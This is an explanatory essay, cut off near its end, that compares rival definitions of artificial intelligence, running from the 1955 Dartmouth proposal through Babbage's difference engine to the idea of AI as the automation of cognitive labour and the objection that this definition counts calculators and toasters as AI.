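# What counts as artificial intelligence: rival definitions and why the term's meaning shifts

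## Where the term came from and what a definition must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or planning a route. The term also refers to the resulting machines and programs. Researchers, companies, legislators and statisticians use it without agreeing on what it covers. Some apply it to any machine that takes over mental work, some only to systems that can handle many kinds of task, and some would stop using the term.

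Whether a pocket calculator counts as AI depends on the definition. Calculators do work that was once a human job. The philosopher Vincent Müller points out in *Philosophy of AI* that before about 1945 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. In 2016 a Stanford University study panel asked whether a calculator is intelligent, in a text republished as AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021). The panel started from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets a thing "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". On that view, the panel wrote, a calculator and a human brain belong on one spectrum and differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. But the panel added that such simple devices bear little resemblance to today's AI.

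In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) weighed the field's main definitions against a set of criteria and was less willing to call a calculator intelligent. Wang observes that most people do not consider an ordinary arithmetic program intelligent, even though it carries out "mental activities" of a kind. People in this dispute agree about what a calculator does but disagree about the term, so it helps to know how the term arose and why people want to define it.

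### The Dartmouth proposal

The earliest known use of the term is in a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, for two months the following summer. Four men signed it. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design an early IBM computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded the mathematical theory of information.

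Their starting point was a conjecture: in principle, people can describe learning, and "any other feature of intelligence", precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They then broke the problem into seven parts:

- programming automatic computers
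- getting a computer to use a language
- arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts
- measuring how much work a calculation takes
- self-improvement
- forming abstractions from sensory data
- the role of randomness in creative thought

Under the first heading they called the computer an "automatic calculator", which was ordinary usage at the time.

The proposal doesn't define intelligence, and its wording supports more than one reading of the new term. Its conjecture covers each feature of intelligence separately, so a machine that simulated only one, even arithmetic, would partly confirm it. The phrase about problems "now reserved for humans" excludes arithmetic, because machines could already do it in 1955. That phrase also ties the term to a date. This is one source of what people now call the AI effect, the habit of withdrawing the label once machines have mastered an ability.

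McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" and gave several accounts of why. The fullest is *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a recollection he wrote without consulting documents. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume on thinking machines, and Shannon, who did not want to seem arrogant, insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*. An automaton here is an abstract mathematical model of a machine. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". In an interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said more casually that he had to call it something. Both times he added that he vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before but had never been able to trace it.

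Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, already had a following and a leader, the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes McCarthy as saying in 1988 that one reason for the new term was to escape association with cybernetics, because he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

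These accounts all come from McCarthy's memory, decades after the event. But they agree that *Automata Studies* disappointed him, and the version in which he chose the name deliberately fits what others reported. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) reproduces passages from two AI historians, Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck, who both describe a dispute over the name at the Dartmouth meeting. Boden lists the candidates as cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing, machine intelligence and artificial intelligence. According to McCorduck, McCarthy argued hard for "artificial intelligence", and some participants never stopped objecting to it.

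"Complex information processing" was the favourite of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth with a working program that proved theorems in logic. They kept to their own phrase for some years. Simon later explained, in a passage dated 1996 on the web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), that his group had also liked "simulation of cognitive processes", but that this had a defect of its own, because dictionaries give "to simulate" the sense of pretending. He concluded that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay and that it might be easier "to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". (He also thought it came from MIT.)

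McCarthy chose the term to distinguish his project from related work and to announce an ambition. Nobody at the time set conditions that a machine had to meet to count as AI. People who appeal to the "original meaning" of AI can therefore cite only a conjecture and a list of aims, and neither determines which machines qualify.

### A field, a kind of system, a goal

Part of the later confusion arises because people use "AI" to mean a research field ("she works in AI"), a kind of system ("the bank uses an AI to check payments") or a goal ("nobody has built real AI yet"). All three remarks can be true at the same time.

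The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found that some definitions describe a discipline, beginning with "the science of" or "the study of", while others describe an object, such as a "machine-based system". The difference matters because the field produces much that nobody would call an AI system. Timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, is an example. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that he proposed it because AI researchers needed to sit at a terminal and watch what their programs did.

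The goal is harder to separate from the field, because the field's name was meant to express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines the field as the attempt to build artificial animals and, for many researchers, artificial persons. But many people in the field are trying to build neither, so Müller distinguishes "classical AI", a research programme to create computer-based agents that have intelligence, from "technical AI", a collection of methods for perception, modelling, planning and action that includes search, optimisation and machine learning. A minority wants to use current methods to pursue the classical goal again, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though its supporters dispute the exact definition.

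*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, offers the best-known scheme for sorting definitions of AI by the goal they set. It uses two dimensions. One is whether the machine should think in a certain way or only act in a certain way. The other is whether the standard is human performance or rationality, which means doing the right thing given what one knows. Definitions by the philosopher John Haugeland (1985), the computer scientist Patrick Winston (1992), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1990) and the textbook writers George Luger and William Stubblefield (1993) can illustrate the four combinations.

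| | Like humans | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Haugeland: making computers think, as "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" | Winston: the study of computations by which a system can perceive, reason and act |
| **Acting** | Kurzweil: making machines perform functions "that require intelligence when performed by people" | Luger and Stubblefield: the part of computer science concerned with "the automation of intelligent behavior" |

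Some definitions don't fit neatly into the grid. Winston's is listed under thinking although it mentions acting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that Luger and Stubblefield "seem to" belong in their cell. Still, the cells can give different answers about what counts as AI. For example, a program that finds the best chess move by checking millions of positions acts rationally within chess but does not think like a human player.

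Russell and Norvig themselves favour acting rationally, and Russell has given that cell a mathematical form. Treat an agent as a function *f* that takes in what the machine has perceived and returns an action. Let *E* be the class of environments it may face, *U* a measure of how well things go there, and *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) the score the agent can expect on that measure. The perfectly rational agent is then

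*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*),

that is, the function with the highest expected score. Usually nobody can build it. An unbeatable chess algorithm is easy to write down and would take far too long to run. Russell therefore sets a more modest standard, the best program that a given machine is able to run.

The formula is precise about nearly everything except how broad a system's abilities must be, which is the point on which users of the term disagree most. The mathematics is the same whether *E* is the game of chess or the whole physical and social world. The other three cells don't specify breadth either, since a system can think or act like a human at one task or at thousands. Anyone who wants "AI" to imply breadth has to add that requirement separately.

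### Three jobs for a definition

Definitions also differ in purpose. Some report how people use a word. Wang calls this kind a "dictionary definition" and says that surveys and statistics can supply it. He thinks that AI, in this sense, is fairly clearly whatever AI researchers have been doing. That may be too narrow, because it reports the usage of only one group. A reader pointed out to Willison that the term means something different to people who know only ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so an accurate dictionary would need at least two entries.

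Another job of a definition is to fix a meaning for a particular purpose, which Wang calls a "working definition". A research team chooses one when it states what it will mean by AI, as does a statistician when deciding which companies to count as AI companies. Survey results cannot refute such a choice, but it may prove useless. Wang argues that researchers cannot avoid choosing a definition, because even those who consider the discussion a waste of time reveal one in what they decide to build and how they test it.

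A definition's remaining job is to decide legal cases. A court has to rule on whether a particular machine is AI, and a company needs to know the answer in advance. Schuett therefore sets requirements that a researcher can do without, such as that people without expert knowledge should in principle be able to apply the definition. It should also not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do. His example of under-inclusion is a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, this car is not AI, even though it is the kind of car a regulator would worry about.

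An objection that defeats a definition used for one purpose may matter little when the same definition is used for another. Suppose a definition counts calculators as AI. The objection that nobody calls a calculator AI is strong evidence against it as a report of how people use the term. Against a working definition, the same objection shows only that the definition is inconvenient, which a good enough purpose could outweigh. For a legal definition, the more pressing question is whether calculators pose risks that people need protection from.

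### Four criteria, and a conflict between two of them

For working definitions Wang proposes four criteria, which he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on the concept of probability.

1. **Close to common usage.** A definition of intelligence has to cover an ordinary human being, and it must not be so tied to human biology or history that no machine could ever qualify. Nor may it cover everything. It can ignore fringe uses, such as the advertiser's "intelligent" for "better".
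2. **A sharp boundary.** Ideally the definition gives conditions that settle every realistic case. Wang warns against leaning on words like "mind", "thinking" or "cognition" without defining them first, since they are as vague as the word they are meant to explain. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should say how to determine the degree.
3. **Fruitful.** It should give research a clear goal and help with design decisions, including which features of human intelligence a machine can do without.
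4. **Simple.** A simple concept is easier to use.

Wang's own proposal, that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is his attempt to do well on all four.

The criteria can conflict. In 1995 the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford asked which parts of computer science belong to AI and answered, in a phrase Wang quotes, "all of them". As a rule, this would mean that any machine that runs a computer program is AI. The boundary is very sharp, because the rule can classify a machine without any debate about its inner life. But it doesn't fit common usage. An electronic calculator that runs a program for addition would count as AI, though most people would say that an adding program is not intelligent.

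One could revise the rule to match how people use the term. Wang reports that many people associate intelligence with being flexible, creative or autonomous, so the revised rule might require a *flexible* program. That would exclude the calculator, as common usage does, but the rule would lose its sharp boundary. Somebody would have to decide how flexible is flexible enough, and two reasonable judges could disagree about the same chess program.

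Wang does not think this kind of conflict has a neutral solution, because the final choice depends on a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, and researchers set the weights subjectively. That seems right, and it explains why the argument over AI so rarely ends with one side conceding. People can agree on all four criteria and every fact about the machines, yet choose different definitions because one cares more about sharpness and another about matching common usage. One definition can still be better than another if it scores higher on every criterion.

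### The vocabulary and the test machines

Three more terms come up constantly in these disputes. *Narrow AI* is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but would lose to children at an unfamiliar variant of chess. A *general-purpose system* can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) mentions writing, coding, translating and generating images. A *large language model* is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and that produces answers by repeatedly making such predictions.

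Definitions are easiest to compare on particular machines. These eight cover most of the disputed ground:

- **An abacus**, a frame of sliding beads on which a person keeps track of a sum.
- **A pocket calculator**, which works out the sum when the person presses the keys.
- **A toaster**, which heats bread and switches itself off.
- **A welding robot**, an arm on a production line that joins metal parts along a programmed path.
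- **A chess program**, which looks ahead through possible moves and picks one.
- **A spam filter**, which sorts unwanted messages out of incoming mail, often by patterns it has learned from earlier messages.
- **A protein-structure predictor**, which works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks.
- **A chatbot built on a large language model**, which answers questions and carries out written requests on almost any subject.

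## The case for defining AI as the automation of cognitive labour

Under one definition of AI, the *cognitive-labour criterion*, a machine is AI if it takes over cognitive rather than physical labour from people. *Cognitive labour* is work that people do by thinking, such as calculating, recognising, deciding or planning, while physical labour includes lifting and digging.

This definition isn't associated with any particular person. Katja Grace (2020) comes close to stating it in *Automated intelligence is not AI* when she writes that people sometimes think of AI as whatever technology ends up automating human cognitive labour, though she raises the idea to question it.

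The criterion can also be phrased as AI taking "cognitive load" off people, but this invites confusion because psychologists use that term for the demand a task makes on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) traces the idea to John Sweller's work on how a task's complexity affects learning and performance. A sheet of paper relieves cognitive load in this sense, though it does no calculating. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) lists pencil and paper with the calculator and the electronic calendar as tools that people use to spare their memory. A machine can also do the sums while its operator has to concentrate harder than before.

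### From muscles to minds

The criterion's main attraction is that it marks a real break in the history of machines, between those that replaced manual work and those that took over information processing. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) observe that machines have been replacing repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution. During the nineteenth century, the new technology increased the need for people to handle routine information, and the number of clerks rose quickly. Computers reversed this by taking over calculating, coordinating and communicating from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

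People have long distinguished automating mental work from automating manual work. In 1825 the printer Thomas Hansard, quoted on the website History of Information, marvelled at a plan to apply machinery "to the work of the head as well as of the hands". In 1948 Norbert Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Frank Rieger of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, draws a similar contrast in a dictionary entry from the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung. He says factory automation advanced over years and decades, but thinks "the automation of intellectual activity" could change much faster.

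Some well-known definitions of AI are similar to the criterion. The mathematician Richard Bellman described AI in 1978 as the automation of activities that people associate with human thinking, such as making decisions and solving problems. Marvin Minsky defined it in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The Dartmouth proposal had earlier described its problem in almost the same way, as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The European institute EISMD, which still uses the Dartmouth wording as its definition, points out that it is counterfactual. It requires only that a human would need intelligence to achieve the same result, not that the machine is intelligent.

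The Minsky and Dartmouth definitions still require deciding which tasks take intelligence, and people disagree about whether long division does. The cognitive-labour definition only requires deciding whether a task is mental work, and hardly anyone disputes that long division is.

A second advantage is that one can apply the criterion without knowing how a machine works. Autor and colleagues mention the cash machine, which took over much of a bank teller's job although it cannot check a signature or make polite conversation. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes an early calculating machine that multiplied by treating numbers as polynomials in powers of ten, which is not how people learn to multiply at school. Such differences don't matter under the criterion. It also doesn't matter whether a programmer wrote the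 machine's rules or the machine learned from examples, or whether the machine understands anything.

The third advantage is stability. Adding a column of figures was mental work in 1790 and still is, so a machine that qualified as AI for doing it still qualifies after people have got used to the machine.

This definition meets some of Wang's four requirements for a working definition better than others. It is simple and gives quick answers in most cases, but it does worse on common usage, and critics complain that it is far too broad. Wang also warns about undefined words, but defenders can reply that they can recognise cognitive labour without a theory of cognition, because people were once paid to do much of it.

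### When calculation was a job

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to compute about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. According to Daston, he had read Adam Smith's account of how a pin factory divides up its work and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

Gaspard de Prony organised his staff in three tiers, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage described in an 1822 open letter to the president of the Royal Society. At the top, five or six distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators then turned the formulas into starting numbers. The sixty to eighty people at the bottom, most of whom knew only elementary arithmetic, filled in the tables by adding and subtracting in a prescribed order.

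The method of differences made this possible. For example, Babbage tested his machine with the formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gaps between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Someone who has never seen the formula can therefore continue the table by addition alone. The next gap is 8 + 2 = 10, so the next value is 61 + 10 = 71. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a few more layers of differences approximate them closely enough over a short stretch. De Prony's second tier calculated new starting numbers at intervals of two hundred, and the third tier filled in the values between them.

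De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". Babbage concluded that a machine could do their job. In his letter he proposed that the second tier give its numbers to an engine instead of to the third tier, which would cut the staff from ninety-six to twelve. His small working model had already produced thirty values of *x*² + *x* + 41 in two and a half minutes. Once the values reached four figures, it was at least as fast as a friend writing them down. Babbage counted the saving in "mental labour" and described the machine as a substitute for "one of the lowest operations of human intellect". Ten years later, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, he argued that dividing mental work, like dividing manual work, lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs.

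This history helps the criterion by giving "taking over cognitive labour" a concrete meaning. De Prony had split a mental task into pieces, and Babbage could say which piece the engine would do and how many people would no longer have to do it.

Babbage never got his engine into regular use, and human computers kept their jobs for more than a century. According to Daston, Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and spent his first day calculating positions of Mercury from eight in the morning until eight at night. When reliable calculating machines spread, people described them in terms very close to the cognitive-labour criterion. According to a French definition from around 1930, a true calculating machine "suppresses in its operation all that could genuinely demand a mental effort".

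Daston doubts that the machines kept this promise. Leslie Comrie, who ran Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, wanted to lease a Hollerith machine, which tabulated numbers from punched cards, to compute positions of the Moon. The old method took 10,000 sums and cost £500 a year. For the new one, clerks would first have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards, and the total cost would be £607. Another lunar calculation had once required only asking one man to do it and waiting four or five months. Now Comrie had to divide it among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper, but the machine operators found the work exhausting. A French railway's head of accounting thought that an operator could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and for only fourteen days in a row each month.

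So a machine can take over a mental task while the total mental effort in the office stays the same or even rises. The criterion still holds if one applies it to the task the machine took over, in this case the sums, and not to the total effort.

Daston also found that the people who introduced calculating machines concluded that calculation had never needed much intelligence, rather than that the machines were intelligent. Prodigies of mental arithmetic, once taken for future mathematicians, became vaudeville acts. In Daston's view, calculating machines became part of the history of AI only in hindsight. The criterion therefore fails as a report of what people have historically meant by machine intelligence, but it is more defensible as a working definition, since nobody denied that the sums were mental labour. Human computers protesting against overtime in 1837 complained of "the oppressive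 and tedious application of the mind".

### Guest's two steps

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest turns the idea into a procedure. She departs from the plain criterion by treating AI as a relationship between people and a technology. The relationship counts as AI if it outsources to the technology "some part, however small, of human cognitive labour". No object is AI by itself, and the same object can have different relationships with different people.

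The first step is to ask whether the artefact takes over any cognitive labour. Someone who adds two numbers on a calculator has to know which numbers they want, which operation to choose and how to work the device, but the calculator does the adding, which they would otherwise have to do themselves. Adding is cognitive labour, so the calculator counts as AI.

The second step is to work out what the relationship does to people. Guest distinguishes three types, which can overlap:

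- **Replacement** leaves people's own abilities roughly as they were. She rates it neutral.
- **Enhancement** gives people a new skill or extends an old one. She rates it beneficial.
- **Displacement** erodes skills and tends to hide the human work that keeps the machine going. She rates it harmful.

The aim in each of her first three examples is to get the result of a calculation. The abacus is a case of enhancement. It does nothing without a skilled user, and Guest writes that it is "merely decorative" if the user forgets how to move the beads. Learning to use one also improves mental arithmetic.

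The calculator takes over the arithmetic itself. For an adult who can already add, she mostly treats this as replacement, because the adult gets a faster answer and forgets little except perhaps long division. But a child who has not yet learned to add can use the calculator to avoid learning, which makes it displacement, and Guest gives this as the reason why schools keep calculators from young children. (Her labels wobble slightly, since in one passage she calls the adult's case "likely enhancement".)

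Her third pair is the digital computer and the human computer, and she concludes that the first displaced the second. The electronic machine took over an occupation that many women had made skilled, and it obscured both their contribution and the programmers' work behind its results. Guest quotes Katherine Johnson, a human computer at NASA. Johnson's colleagues asked her to check the trajectory that the new machines had calculated, and it was correct.

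Guest then applies the same steps to devices that few people would connect with AI. The alarm clock replaced the knocker-upper, whom workers paid to wake them, and the camera enhances human vision and memory. She classes image generators, companion chatbots and language models that write essays as displacement.

The last verdict doesn't follow from the procedure as easily as the others. Guest's judgement of a calculator depends on who is using it, and the same should presumably be true of a chatbot. A practised writer who gets a chatbot to draft a routine letter seems more like the adult with the calculator than the child. Guest would answer that a chatbot, unlike a calculator, also conceals the labour of the people who supplied and cleaned its data. That is a serious complaint, but it is about a different harm from losing a skill. Anyone who disagrees with her about it can still accept her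 first step.

The first step also makes her definition stable. Guest argues that chess programs remain AI whether or not they are state of the art, and that nobody should restrict the term to neural networks or language models just because the industry currently sells those. Her definition extends the history of AI back to antiquity and includes astrolabes, sextants and the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device that modelled the heavens.

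Guest can call all of these AI without claiming that machines think. She writes that machines *appear* to perform cognitive labour, and insists that people are always somewhere behind the appearance.

### Chollet's "cognitive automation"

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, describes the technology in much the same way but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the name. He defines cognitive automation as encoding human abstractions in software and using it to automate tasks that people normally perform. Programmers can encode these abstractions by writing rules by hand or by fitting a curve to many examples, which is how he describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Chollet puts nearly all existing AI in this category, on the same spectrum as ordinary programming.

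He contrasts it with *cognitive assistance* and *cognitive autonomy*. Assistance means using AI to help people understand the world and make better decisions. It needs no new technology. An image generator is a form of automation, but it becomes assistance when a company builds it into a tool that supports human designers. Autonomy would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and cope with situations nobody had prepared them for.

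Chollet thinks only the last of these would deserve the word "intelligence", which he takes to mean adaptation to the unknown across an unknown range of tasks. He therefore calls the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" a category error. He compares AI to a cartoon, which can become more and more realistic without coming to life.

When Chollet wrote this, driverless taxis were only starting to carry passengers in San Francisco. His remarks about what machines cannot do are therefore a poor guide to later systems, but his distinction doesn't depend on them. He and Guest both believe that the field's products automate mental work. Guest concludes that "AI" should apply to all such products, back to the abacus, whereas Chollet regrets the term for the same reason. People can use the cognitive-labour criterion to identify machines that automate thinking, but not to decide whether "intelligence"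 is a good word for what those machines have.

### The economists' grid

Economists have the most systematic way of sorting the work that machines take over. Autor and colleagues classify tasks as cognitive or manual, and as routine or non-routine. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are everyday activities for most adults, but they counted as non-routine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules. The economists quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell".

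| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. *Computers replace people.* | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others. *Computers make people more productive.* |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. *Computers replace people.* | Cleaning, truck driving. *Computers have little effect.* |

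The sentences in italics are the predictions that Autor and colleagues made. Their model leaves out non-routine manual work and describes the rest with one equation:

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

*Q* is output, *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour, *C* is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers are in the same bracket because either can do the other's job, so when computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls with their price. Non-routine labour is outside the bracket, and adding computers makes each hour of it more valuable, just as a better search tool makes a lawyer's research more valuable.

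The American data fitted this quite well. The economists scored jobs on each kind of task and set the average for 1960 at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine cognitive work had fallen to about the 44th percentile, while the average for non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to about the 62nd. The decline in routine tasks was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. This is evidence that one can use employment records to observe machines taking over cognitive labour, without examining how the machines work.

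Language models disturbed this pattern because, according to *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), they mainly target the non-routine cognitive tasks that economists had long thought immune. The paper cites an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) adds that the most exposed jobs are well paid and require degrees. Researchers still use the grid, though. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on economically valuable tasks, uses a later version with five categories to check its classification of knowledge work.

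The grid in the 2003 paper sorts tasks and has no cell for AI. Some economists have since added one, but not where the cognitive-labour criterion would put it. Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, replaces "routine" with "codifiable" and reserves the term "AI" for non-codifiable work, assigning cognitive tasks to "AI" and manual tasks to "physical AI". Codifiable cognitive work goes to "enterprise software". Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguishes AI from traditional computing by whether the knowledge involved is tacit or explicit.

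The criterion covers the top row of the grid, while Talamàs's definition covers the right-hand column, so the two classify a machine that diagnoses illness the same way but payroll software differently.

Talamàs's distinction is closer to how people talk, but it may be less stable. In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, which suggests that tasks could become codifiable as programmers improved. Talamàs can reasonably reply that a machine that has learned to read handwriting from examples still doesn't follow rules that a person could write out. It has what he calls "machine tacit knowledge", so the task still counts as non-codifiable. But applying his distinction requires finding out how the machine does its job, which the cognitive labour criterion allows people to ignore.

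The grid also shows that the criterion can be hard to apply, because the border between manual and cognitive work is not always clear. Autor and colleagues class truck driving as manual. Pasquinelli (2018) uses driving to argue that supposedly manual work is full of cognition, since drivers have to follow the law and also unwritten local customs, which differ between Mumbai and Oslo. The best response is probably to apply the criterion to the part of a job that the machine takes over. Engines already do the physical part of moving goods, and a self-driving system takes over the watching and deciding, so it qualifies as AI even if "driver" counts as a manual occupation.

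### The verdict on the eight machines

| Machine | What it takes over | Place in the grid | AI by the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Remembering the running total | Routine cognitive | Yes, for a small part of the work |
| Pocket calculator | Doing the sum | Routine cognitive | Yes |
| Toaster | Watching the bread and deciding when to stop | Routine manual | Yes, narrowly |
| Welding robot | Holding and moving the torch | Routine manual | No |
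| Chess program | Choosing a move | Cognitive, and non-routine for a human player | Yes |
| Spam filter | Judging which messages are unwanted | Cognitive, and routine only if fixed rules are enough | Yes |
| Protein-structure predictor | Inferring a shape from a sequence | Non-routine cognitive | Yes |
| Chatbot | Writing, explaining, answering questions | Non-routine cognitive | Yes |

The abacus automates cognitive labour only if holding a number in memory is enough. *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation, A Case Study* (2022) argues that with an abacus, or even Blaise Pascal's mechanical calculator of the 1640s, "the human still does all the thinking". This is plausible for the abacus, whose user carries out every step, but much less so for Pascal's machine, which carried out the addition.

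The phrase "takes over" does not easily fit the protein-structure predictor. Biologists mostly found protein shapes through slow laboratory experiments, and there were no teams of people inferring them from sequences by hand. The criterion covers the predictor only if one reads it counterfactually, like the Dartmouth wording, to include work that would be cognitive labour if a person did it.

A toaster counts as AI under this definition because its timer automates cognitive labour. Grace describes how someone making toast at a fire had to keep looking at the bread, recognise how done it was and adjust. The electric element only replaces the fire as the source of heat, so the toaster mainly saves attention and judgement. One could reject this conclusion by following Autor and colleagues, who count monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line as a manual task. But then much watching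 and checking would no longer count as cognitive labour, which defenders of the definition can hardly want.

The criterion excludes only one of the eight machines, the welding robot, and only if "cognitive rather than physical" refers to the kind of labour a machine *mainly* takes over. Welding also involves some cognitive labour, since a human welder has to see the joint and steer the torch. The robot doesn't need to see the joint because the factory delivers every part to exactly the same place, an arrangement that Autor and colleagues, following Herbert Simon, describe as a substitute for flexibility. Under Guest's wording, taking over any part of cognitive labour, "however small", is enough, so the welding robot would also be AI.

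## The objection that this definition lets in calculators and toasters

The cognitive-labour criterion counts seven of the eight test machines as AI, including a toaster. Many people would conclude that something has gone wrong, and one can turn their reaction into an argument:

1. A term is useful only if it excludes something.
2. Nearly every device that handles information takes over some cognitive labour.
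3. So if "AI" means whatever takes over cognitive labour, the term is useless.

Wang has a similar worry when he warns that defining intelligence as broadly as possible would make the concept "vacant and trivial".

The argument is invalid as it stands, because a term that covered every information-handling device would still exclude hammers, ladders and steam engines. Critics have to add that people need the word "AI" mainly to tell information-handling devices apart. That is often true, but it depends on who is using the word and why.

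### Does a useful term have to exclude something?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the classic defence of the idea that a word needs a contrast. In his example, a philosopher persuades everyone that all words are vague. "Vague" then no longer contrasts with "clear", so speakers would drop it as "a useless word" and invent a new pair of terms for the old distinction. Likewise, if calculators, payroll software and chatbots all count as AI, people will soon want another word for chatbots.

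Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, quotes this passage and thinks it proves less than Malcolm supposed. Even if all words are vague, people can still call the water in one brook clearer than the water in another. Applying a term to a whole class can also point out a likeness between that class and other things, and Grant thinks one should ask whether the likeness is genuine. An adding machine and a chatbot are alike in that both do work that people otherwise do by thinking.

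Ernest Gellner, another critic of the argument from contrast, borrowed a joke about it from George Santayana. In the joke, very poor Spanish peasants eat only lentils, so nothing in their diet contrasts with lentils, and therefore they eat nothing. In the philosophy forum thread *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'*, cherryorchard (2024) asks what is wrong with the argument Gellner was mocking. One participant answers that a meaningful word only has to pick out some, but not all, of the things under discussion.

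How much a word excludes therefore depends on the topic, and information theory can measure this. If a share *p* of the things under discussion are AI, learning that one of them is AI conveys log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Seven of the eight test machines count as AI, so the label conveys only 0.19 bits there. In a hardware shop where seven products in a hundred take over any cognitive labour, it conveys 3.8 bits.

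### Useless for what purpose?

The definition's breadth helps a historian of automation, who can include Babbage's engine, payroll software and the chatbot in one history while leaving out the steam hammer. A "contains AI" label would be useless to someone shopping for a toaster if every toaster qualified. The breadth matters more in law, where some statutes define AI loosely enough to cover devices as simple as a sundial, and a definition can impose duties on people.

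Researchers disagree about how broad the definition should be. The computer scientist Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, defends a "big tent" against Wang. He objects to using narrow definitions to dictate what counts as AI and so limit the field. He also thinks that AI is not one thing and that policymakers should write rules sector by sector, for specific technologies. A broad definition would do less harm under such rules, because a hospital regulator could ask what a diagnostic program does to patients without first deciding whether it is AI.

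But Stone's preferred definition is narrower than the cognitive-labour criterion. It covers computational technologies inspired by the ways people use "their nervous systems and bodies" to sense, learn, reason and act, so it excludes an ordinary toaster.

### Dictionaries, ovens and chocolate rabbits

The claim that nearly every information-handling device takes over some cognitive labour has few obvious exceptions. One is a telephone line, which mainly saves walking, because it carries words that a messenger would otherwise have carried on foot.

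In an undated draft about defining AI, Dominik Lukeš criticizes the common definition of AI as a computer system that does things people typically need intelligence to do. He points out that this describes almost anything a computer can do. People need intelligence to multiply, so a calculator qualifies. They also need it to remember words, so a dictionary more or less qualifies too.

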